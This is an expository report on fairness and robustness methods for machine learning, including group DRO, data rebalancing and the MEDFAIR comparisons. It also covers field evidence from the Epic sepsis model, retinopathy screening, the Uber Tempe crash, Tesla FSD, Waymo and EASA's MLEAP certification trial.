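Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 41 points and lowers average accuracy by two, but the worst group is tiny. Among 10,000 photographs in CelebA's proportions, about 85 show blond men. If they are the worst group under ordinary training, group DRO prevents at least 35 errors on them and causes about 235 on everyone else. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. In a safety-critical system it might be, if the prevented errors are missed hazards and the new ones are mostly false alarms.

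Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and kept the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. On CelebA, ordinary training reached 79.7% on the worst group, subsampling 85.6% and group DRO 86.9%. Group DRO's lead over ordinary training shrank from 41 points to 7, probably because ordinary training was tuned more carefully.

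Group DRO clearly beat the simple methods only on MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% against 69.6% for reweighting. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI affects only a small part of the data, so the information lost through complete rebalancing outweighs the benefit.

A network can become more accurate on its worst group when 97% of its training images are removed, and Idrissi and colleagues use results like this to question the advice to collect more data. They also concede that the test tasks may be too easy. Even the best method in these experiments was wrong on about one in ten images from the worst group. A detector that must find 999 out of 1,000 pedestrians needs far more examples of every kind, and discarding nearly all the daytime footage of adults would probably make it less accurate for everyone.

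Generated images could enlarge a small group without discarding any data, but a generator whose training data include only 56 water birds on land has little variety to draw on. In the TinyImageNet experiments on adversarial training, generated images helped much more when the generator was trained on a broader collection. The same probably holds for rare groups of patients or pedestrians.

### Missing group labels

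All these corrections require someone to record which group each example belongs to. Patients may decline to give their ethnicity, privacy rules may prevent a company from storing it, and nobody may know the ethnicity of a pedestrian in a video. In 2020, Larrazabal and colleagues found that most public medical image datasets did not state patients' sex, and named the X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR as an example. Researchers later used patients' age, sex and race for that collection.

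Idrissi and colleagues measured how much missing group labels affect worst-group accuracy. Developers need group labels in the training set to rebalance the data, and in the validation set to choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Without group labels in the validation set, they can only choose the model with the highest average accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets. The fourth is a collection of online comments that the network has to classify as toxic or not.

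| Method | Needs group labels in training | Labelled validation set | Unlabelled validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting by answer | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Ordinary training with a validation set that had group labels did better than group DRO without one. Developers who can label only some of their data should therefore start with the validation set, and they need labels in the test set anyway to measure the result. A hospital could ask a few thousand patients for consent to record their ethnicity, instead of recording it for everyone whose images go into training. However, the patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the hospital would still need to establish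 whether the law permits the processing.

Just Train Twice is meant to find the neglected examples without group labels. It trains a network briefly, then repeats the examples that network gets wrong many times in a second round of training, on the assumption that these are the ones where the shortcut fails. Reweighting by answer, which only balances blond against not blond, was simpler and worked better on average.

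Methods for removing labelling mistakes instead discard examples with a high loss, on the assumption that their labels are wrong. Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, tried this on the COMPAS records after deliberately changing some labels. Discarding these examples raised accuracy but increased the differences between men and women, both in error rates and in the share of people predicted to reoffend. The smallest combination of sex and outcome had the highest loss throughout training, so its examples would be discarded first.

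A high loss alone cannot show whether an example is mislabelled or merely rare. A detector that performs poorly on children at night will have a high loss on correctly labelled images of them, so automatic cleaning could delete the images most needed to improve it. Roh and colleagues prevent this by limiting how far cleaning can change each group's share of the data, but their method again requires group labels. Without them, people should check the images before the program deletes any.

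Some useful ways to group people when testing a pedestrian detector require no sensitive personal data. Testers can compare miss rates by people's height or by their contrast with the background. This works when the physical cause of a difference is already known. It would not reveal, for example, that the detector misses people wearing a type of clothing that nobody thought to record.

### Fairness methods on medical images

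In *MEDFAIR*, the largest of these comparisons, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 networks on ten datasets of real patients' images, including X-rays, eye and brain scans, and skin photographs. They compared ordinary training with ten fairness methods, including group DRO, resampling, and methods that try to remove information about a patient's age or sex from the network's internal representation. They measured the overall AUC, the AUC of the worst group, and the gap in AUC between the best and worst groups.

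Ordinary training produced differences between groups in most of the datasets. None of the alternatives was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three measures. SWAD, which averages the network's parameters over many training steps and does not use group labels, had the best average rank for overall and worst-group AUC.

The statistical test behind this null result could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement, because it compares the methods' ranks across ten datasets, four of which have fewer than 500 images or scans. The comparison does rule out a large and consistent benefit from any of these methods. Zong and colleagues think no method gives such a benefit because real datasets have several problems at once, such as too few images of one group, more labelling errors in another and different rates of disease, while most methods address only one. This agrees with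 Chen and colleagues' split of the error into bias, variance and noise, which each need a different remedy.

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* found that large vision networks usually reach equality between groups by levelling down, which means getting worse on the better-served group, and often on both. *MEDFAIR* cites this finding, but its best-performing method, SWAD, tended to improve results for every group, though it sometimes widened the gap between them. A hospital that judged SWAD by the gap alone could reject it even when it improved results for every group. Zong and colleagues recommend worst-group performance as the criterion for diagnosis, and equality between groups for sharing out scarce resources such as intensive-care beds.

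Changing how the final version of a network is chosen did help, and it takes little extra effort. Developers normally train many versions and keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues instead kept the version with the best worst-group AUC, choosing among those where no group could do better without another doing worse. This significantly improved worst-group AUC and did not significantly reduce overall AUC. Idrissi and colleagues' results on the validation set also support choosing by worst-group performance.

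Newer medical networks start from foundation models, which learn from large, broad collections of images before developers adapt them to a task. *FairMedFM* (2024) provides a way to compare the fairness of 20 such models on 17 datasets, and describes this kind of evaluation as still at an early stage.

### Equal at one hospital and unequal at the next

Zong and colleagues also trained networks on chest X-rays from one source and tested them on X-rays from another, and did the same with brain scans from two types of scanner. Again, no method was significantly better than ordinary training. Some methods that had ranked above ordinary training on the original data ranked below it on the new data.

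Equal miss rates can become unequal at a new hospital even if the change affects everyone's images in the same way. Suppose a network gives ill patients normally distributed scores, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in group B. An alarm threshold of 1 is one standard deviation below the mean in both groups, so the network misses 16% of ill patients in each. At the second hospital, a different scanner lowers every score by 1, and the network misses 50% of ill patients in group A and 31% in group B.

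The two groups had equal miss rates at the first hospital because the threshold happened to suit both there. A new threshold can make the rates equal again, but only after the second hospital has collected enough confirmed cases from both groups, which may take years for a rare disease.

Recent tests on tables of personal data suggest that such fragility is common. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight practices on slightly different versions of the same dataset. For US census records, they used an algorithm to infer which attributes influence others. The data did not settle some questions, such as whether sex influences occupation or occupation influences how the records relate to sex, so they generated an artificial dataset for each possibility and trained functions on both.

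In the first dataset, removing features such as working hours and marital status widened the gap between men and women in correctly predicted high incomes by 0.15. In the second, removing features narrowed the gap in every case tested. Advice about which features to include could therefore help or harm, depending on information that is not in the data.

Two methods that correct a finished function's answers also failed to give stable results in most cases. One of them sets a separate threshold for each group, which would be hard to do in a car because the detector would have to recognise that someone is a child before choosing the threshold for detecting her. The program of Monjezi and colleagues searches for datasets on which a practice fails, so their results show that small changes can undo a fairness correction, but not how often this normally happens.

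### What a pedestrian audit should hold constant

An audit measures differences in an existing function without retraining it. Auditors comparing how well a pedestrian detector finds children and adults have to decide which circumstances to hold constant, because the two groups differ in more than age. In an invented example, a detector missed 10% of children and 3.3% of adults at night. To hold apparent height constant, the auditors could divide the same encounters by how tall the person appears in the image.

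| Height in the image | Adults | Adults missed | Children | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 pixels | 700 | 7 (1%) | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |
| 80 pixels or less | 200 | 23 (11.5%) | 60 | 9 (15%) |
| All | 900 | 30 (3.3%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |

If the children had appeared large in the images as often as the adults did, the detector would have missed 5.3% of the children. The gap in miss rates between children and adults would have shrunk from 6.7 to 1.9 percentage points, so most of it is associated with children appearing smaller.

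It would be wrong to conclude that children are almost as safe as adults. Children may appear small in the test images because the testers happened to film them from farther away, which is a defect of the test, but they also appear small because they are short, which is also true on the road. Auditors should therefore first compare children and adults at the same distance, in the same light and behind the same kinds of obstacle, to find out whether a child is in more danger than an adult in the same situation.

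Comparing children and adults of equal height in the image shows how to address the gap in detection between them. If the gap disappears, a higher-resolution camera may help more than additional images of children. If it remains, the detector probably has trouble with children's proportions or movements, and more images of them are the better remedy.

To compare detection across skin tones, auditors should use people filmed at the same time of day and under the same street lighting, since one group may appear more often in night footage. But also matching people by how bright they look in the image would remove the effect that could make a detector miss people with dark skin at night. Auditors should treat occlusion as they treat height. They should match the obstacle and not the visible share of the body, because a parked car that hides a child completely may leave an adult's head visible.

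Auditors usually have to judge age, sex and skin tone from the footage, which they cannot do for a distant figure in the dark. If they leave out everyone they are unsure about, they remove many of the people the detector is most likely to miss. The audit then underestimates the miss rates and may also underestimate the gap between groups. Staging the encounters with volunteers solves this problem but gives fewer trials, and comparing two groups can take thousands.

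Audits also need to look at combinations of attributes. Larrazabal and colleagues refer to an audit of face-recognition systems in which the systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Suppose a detector misses 8% of darker-skinned women and 2% of everyone else, with four equally large groups. An audit by sex would report 5% for women, and one by skin tone would report 5% for darker-skinned people, so neither would reveal the 8% rate. *MEDFAIR* considers one attribute at a time, so it could not have found such a group either.

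### Studies that find little or no trade-off

Rebalancing lowered average accuracy somewhat in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, whereas balanced X-ray data helped both sexes. Property tax is the clearest case in which accuracy and fairness improve together. When Smith and colleagues added property characteristics to their simulated assessments, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 US counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In the other 1,151 counties, at least one of the two did not change significantly.

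They also started from the assessments that counties use and added census data about the neighbourhood. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and the other 9 had a trade-off. Trade-offs were slightly more common than with the weaker starting point, a model with very few features.

A model with little information about a house predicts a value close to the local average. It therefore overestimates cheap houses and underestimates expensive ones, which makes the tax unfair. More information moves the predictions away from the average and corrects both the errors and the unfairness. A thermal camera could have a similar effect on a pedestrian detector.

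The comparison does not apply to developers who have already chosen their sensors and collected their data. Smith and colleagues changed the information available to the model, while Sagawa and colleagues changed how the network weighted the same examples. Tax assessors also measure fairness by how errors vary with the price of a house, and a $10,000 error counts the same in either direction. In a braking system, hazards are rare, one type of error can kill, and the threshold trades misses against false alarms however fair the detector is.

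The result also depends on the measure of fairness. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) applied 12 fairness methods to three datasets on income, reoffending and credit, and found that the pattern of trade-offs changed with the fairness measure they chose. A claim that a method does not reduce accuracy is therefore incomplete without the fairness measure used. For a detector in a car, that measure should be each group's miss rate at the threshold the car actually uses. Ji, Ma and colleagues also call the trade-off between fairness and robustness inevitable, which is a strong claim to base on three tables of personal data.

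Making property tax assessments more accurate does not guarantee that they become fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal corrects a real error, but Smith and colleagues point out that the tax can become less fair when most of the corrections go to expensive homes. Car manufacturers could likewise make a pedestrian detector less fair if they improve it mainly in response to complaints from drivers, who notice when the car brakes and nobody is there but may never learn that it missed a child on the pavement.

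## Evidence from systems in use in hospitals and on roads

Researchers can count a function's errors in an experiment because their dataset contains the right answers, whereas on a hospital ward or a road somebody has to notice each error and record it. Field records are therefore less complete, but they come from real patients and real traffic. They also reflect the whole system, including sensors, hand-written rules and staff. Any of these can prevent a learned function's errors from doing harm, or can cause an accident on its own.

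### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the data in the record. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

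In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed*.

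*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model, at the standard alert threshold, detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. If 7% of hospital stays involve sepsis, a model with these rates raises an alert in almost a fifth of all stays and misses two thirds of sepsis cases.

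Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts Epic's analysis but calls this definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The researchers also excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis and had started treatment, when even an accurate alert is no longer useful.

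Outsiders therefore know the size of the training set, the type of label and one doubtful input, but not which patients the data came from, because Epic's sepsis model is proprietary. With 405,000 encounters in the training set, a simple shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the model's errors. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic's training data may have contained too few such patients, but sepsis may also be harder to predict in them however many examples a developer has.

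### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, where the old version kept running silently. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. For the table, they chose the threshold at each site so that the new version found 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

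| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. The model would find far fewer cases in Michigan at Emory's threshold of 37, even though both sites had adjusted the model to their own patients. MetroHealth has the lowest false-alarm rate, but a patient flagged there is less likely to develop sepsis than one flagged in Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

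The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour until a blood count result arrives, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a result. If we count these patients as missed, as in the last row of the table, the share of sepsis cases the model finds falls from 60% to 42% in Michigan and to 54% at Emory.

The number of alerts also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient in Michigan received 93. In the 60% figure, a patient counts as found if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. If each score counts separately, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for every correct warning of sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 per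 hospital stay but only 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting per stay is reasonable if the hospital uses the model to draw up a watchlist, but counting per prediction is more relevant if every alert interrupts a nurse.

The study shows that the new version is better, but not whether local training data caused the improvement. Epic also changed the type of model and addressed the earlier problems with its inputs and labels, and none of the four sites tested the new version without local adjustment.

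Alerts can also change the data that researchers later use to evaluate them. The study's definition of sepsis requires organ dysfunction, a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, a false alarm can be recorded as sepsis. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version's launch, which is somewhat reassuring, but all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version. The definition also excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so the count may omit the model's most dangerous misses. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

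Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group. However, they compared AUCs, which can be similar even when miss rates at a shared threshold differ, as with the chest X-rays of men and women. Some groups were also very small. Michigan had 32 Asian patients with sepsis, and if the model found 19 of them, its true detection rate for that group could be anywhere from about 40% to 76%.

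By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Independent evaluations cover only a small part of this use. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health searched for external tests of all of Epic's prediction tools and found 22 studies, covering 34 sites. Hospitals with the staff to publish such studies may also manage the alerts better.

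### Eye photographs that the system refused

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Google developed a learned function that detects it in photographs of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the system and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics in Thailand. Before the system was introduced, nurses first assessed each photograph themselves and then sent it to an eye doctor. Beede and colleagues found that the nurses' ability to assess the photographs varied.

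Conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance, and it rejected poor-quality photographs. An earlier test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, had used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all good enough to assess. It could measure how well the function read acceptable photographs, but not how often clinics would produce unacceptable ones. Suppose the function detects 95% of disease in the photographs it accepts but rejects one in five. If disease is equally common in the rejected photographs, the function itself finds only 76% of cases.

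If a screening system does not grade a patient's image, the next step depends on the clinic. Withholding a grade is safer than giving an unreliable one if the patient then sees a specialist, but unnecessary referrals take up patients' time and appointments that others need. A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, for reasons that included eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. The combined figure does not show how many were referred because of an ungradable image.

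Adding poor-quality photographs to the training data might have let the function assess more of them, though this is a guess. It would not help if a dark photograph doesn't show the damage at all. In that case, a better camera or a darker room would be the right investment.

### Changing classifications in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, but the street had lighting. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

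| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
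| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Instead, it treated the object as stationary or predicted typical behaviour for the new class, such as a vehicle following its lane. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but for more than four seconds the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

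A test that measures only whether the system detects an object would have scored this as a success from 5.6 seconds before impact. A test used to support a safety claim also has to count it as a miss when the system detects someone but doesn't respond in time.

The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking only gradually. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Its designers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and they relied on the human operator to handle real emergencies. Even after that second, the software did not brake at its maximum, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent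 the collision.

The operator was looking towards her phone until about a second before impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

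None of these causes concerns training data. Uber's images may have included too few people pushing bicycles across a road at night, which could explain the unstable classifications, but so could overlapping shapes or poor combination of the sensor data. The NTSB says the system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly because its design did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber made three changes that could make the car safer without new training images: it had the software keep an object's movement history, let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision, and made Volvo's braking available again.

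### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

A runtime monitor is a separate check that rejects seemingly unreliable inputs or outputs during operation. The Thai system's refusals had this purpose. In Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), a monitor is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver, who must supervise the car at all times. Tesla introduced this monitor in 2021, when it began to rely on cameras alone instead of cameras and radar.

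The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal and one causing an injury. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, in each of which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

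On 18 March 2026, NHTSA raised the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July it sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One concerned an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", as iFeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports, citing Electrek. In September, Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật* still described the investigation as an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA decides on a recall.

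Tesla could not identify all crashes with FSD switched on because of what NHTSA calls "data and labeling limitations" in the company's crash records, so the true number may be higher than nine.

It is unclear whether Tesla trained the software on enough images with glare. If the sun blinds a camera completely, more training images would not help, but a radar could still detect the vehicle ahead, and a better monitor could warn the driver sooner. Tesla began developing an improved monitor in June 2024 and estimates that it might have affected three of the nine crashes.

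### Waymo and school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own account of the cause. A software feature moves the car out of the way if it is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. This feature had caused no such problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict the behaviour of other road users. After that release, the software in some cars wrongly treated the car as blocking the school bus.

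Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. The filing identifies the component that changed, but not whether Waymo had retrained it on different data, replaced the model or rewritten some rules. The case is clear evidence that updating one part of a system can make an older, unchanged part dangerous. Testing only the new prediction method's accuracy would probably not have revealed the problem.

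Violations continued after the update, and at least one had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it. The immediate error was the remote assistant's, although more training images of school buses might have made the query unnecessary.

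In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Neither statement shows how well the cars now behave, because nobody has published how many school buses they encountered before and after the update. Schools close in summer, and Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had asked Waymo not to operate while students were travelling to and from school. The summer closure, and the request if Waymo followed it, would reduce violations even if the software had not changed.

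### Crash rates per mile

For crashes, Waymo does publish the miles its cars drive. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo's own peer-reviewed study from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The comparison group is human drivers, whose crash rates the study derives from police-reported crashes and state figures on miles driven. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives these reductions:

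| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury | 85% |
| At intersections | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 92% |
| With cyclists and motorcyclists | 82% |

Serious crashes are rare, so these percentages have wide margins of error. For example, if human drivers were expected to have 13 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had two, the reduction would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 98%. The distance of 56.7 million miles is far too short to compare death rates, since human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over it at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

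The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has since made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Their crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, according to TechSpot, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though its cars had driven few miles there and the company did not yet offer a full public service.

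The low figure for San Francisco may reflect differences in which crashes reach police records. If Waymo's true reduction there were 71%, as in Los Angeles, but the records contained all of Waymo's crashes and only 45% of comparable human crashes, the reduction would appear to be about 36%. The independent author does not share the company's interest in the result, but both studies still depend on how completely other people report their crashes.

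The two studies agree, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the cities where the company is well established. The studies do not measure how well the learned functions perform by themselves, since the cars also rely on several types of sensor, hand-written rules and remote staff. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. Waymo's study appeared online in May 2025, three months before the release that caused the school-bus problem, but even a study covering that autumn would have found no collisions from it.

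### Missing miles and changing software

Few other companies allow such a comparison. TechSpot notes that companies have to report crashes but not the miles their vehicles drive. Tesla's nine crashes could have happened over ten thousand miles in heavy glare or ten million, so the risk per mile is unknown. The total mileage of all FSD cars would not help much, because the crashes need to be compared with the distance driven in poor visibility. Similarly, the 12 citations need to be compared with the number of stopped school buses the vehicles encountered.

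Companies can also choose which statistics to publish. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in a complaint to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety figures. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring every company to report the same kinds of events, along with the number of miles driven or times the system was used, but errors that nobody noticed will still go unreported.

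Software updates make it harder to collect enough data about any one version. The Waymo release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months. An average over several years would understate that release's violation rate because it would include better versions, and an average over only those two months would describe software that is no longer in use. If a company replaces its software every two months, a test that needs two years of driving combines about twelve versions. The result supports a claim about the latest version only if that version is no worse than the earlier ones, and the school-bus release gives reason to doubt that assumption.

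Differences between groups of people are the hardest to measure in use. The Waymo study separates crashes by type, and dividing a type with few crashes by the age or skin tone of the people involved leaves even fewer in each group. Suppose a fleet has ten crashes with pedestrians and three of them involve children. If children account for a tenth of all encounters with pedestrians, the expected number is one, but three or more would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Estimating children's share of encounters also requires counting the children the cars passed safely.

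## Certification trials and reports from engineers

An aircraft manufacturer has to produce evidence for approval before it has any record of a function in use. The team on MLEAP, the EASA project described in the first section, practised this from May 2022 to May 2024 by trying to meet the objectives in EASA's guidance for the three uses in the table. The project had a budget of €1.475 million, according to slides from EASA (2024). EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) gives the full results, although the agency does not necessarily share the team's views.

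| Use | Task | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Turn air traffic controllers' radio instructions into text | At most 10% word errors | 11.4% on recordings from French airports, 91.1% on others |
| Damage inspection | Find dents and lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | Average precision of 62% for dents and 41% for strikes |
| ACAS Xu | Tell a drone how to turn to avoid a collision | Reproduce reference tables | 94% accuracy on some instructions, in an earlier study |

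A trial like this can show whether engineers can produce the evidence a regulator asks for, and how much work it takes. The team did not track any of the functions in service, so the trial cannot show whether those with good evidence later prove safe.

### Attempts to measure completeness and representativeness

The team found more than 80 methods for assessing a dataset and selected about 20 for testing, none of which could isolate completeness or representativeness. EASA explains that developers would have to know the full range of real conditions, and how often each occurs, to measure either property objectively. The methods therefore rely on indirect signs.

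One method reduces each image to a point on a plot, on the assumption that a complete and representative dataset gives an even spread of points. The team applied it to the damage photographs before and after adding artificially altered copies. Adding the copies made the points denser but reduced the area they covered. The team interpreted the higher density as better completeness and the smaller area as worse representativeness. One could equally argue that near-copies add no new conditions and that a smaller area means lower completeness, so the plot is not much use for deciding whether a dataset passes.

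Another method records which parts of the network respond to each image. The pattern was the same with and without the altered copies, so the network had apparently learned nothing from them. For speech, the team tried four ways of converting recordings into lists of numbers, but none reflected what the speaker meant, so the team could not use them to check whether the recordings covered every type of instruction.

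Cleanlab, an open-source tool, was more useful for routine checks. Among 3,659 training photographs of dents, it marked 284 as blurry and 143 as near-duplicates, so people can check those first. But it only examines images already in the dataset, so it cannot detect gaps in the data, such as a lack of photographs of dents in the rain.

### Speech recognition outside French airports

Airbus had recorded about 150 hours of speech, all at French airports, with French and Chinese accents. The team compared Airbus's system with a much larger network that others had trained on public recordings. It measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The second test set, ATCO2, contains about an hour of speech from other airports, with accents including Czech, German and Australian.

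| System | Airbus recordings | ATCO2 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus's system | 11.4% | 91.1% |
| Larger network, as downloaded | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| Larger network, after further training on Airbus's recordings | 14.8% | 29.9% |

Airbus's system is the best of the three on the French recordings, where it comes close to the target, but by far the worst on ATCO2. In many of the image experiments described earlier, the ranking of models stayed the same when conditions changed, but here it reversed. Further training on French recordings also helped the larger network on ATCO2, so examples from one country can help elsewhere if the network has already learned from varied speech.

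The team attributes the drop to unfamiliar accents, different recording equipment, and names of airports and airlines that were absent from the training data. The comparison changes all three at once, so it cannot separate their effects. On recordings from simulated air traffic control, Airbus's system had word error rates of 91% for German speakers, 88% for Swiss Germans and 90% for French-speaking Swiss. The system was trained on French accents, so if accent were the main problem, the error rate for French-speaking Swiss should have been noticeably lower. Equipment and vocabulary probably matter at least as much. If so, collecting dozens of accents at French airports might not be enough to make the system work in Prague.

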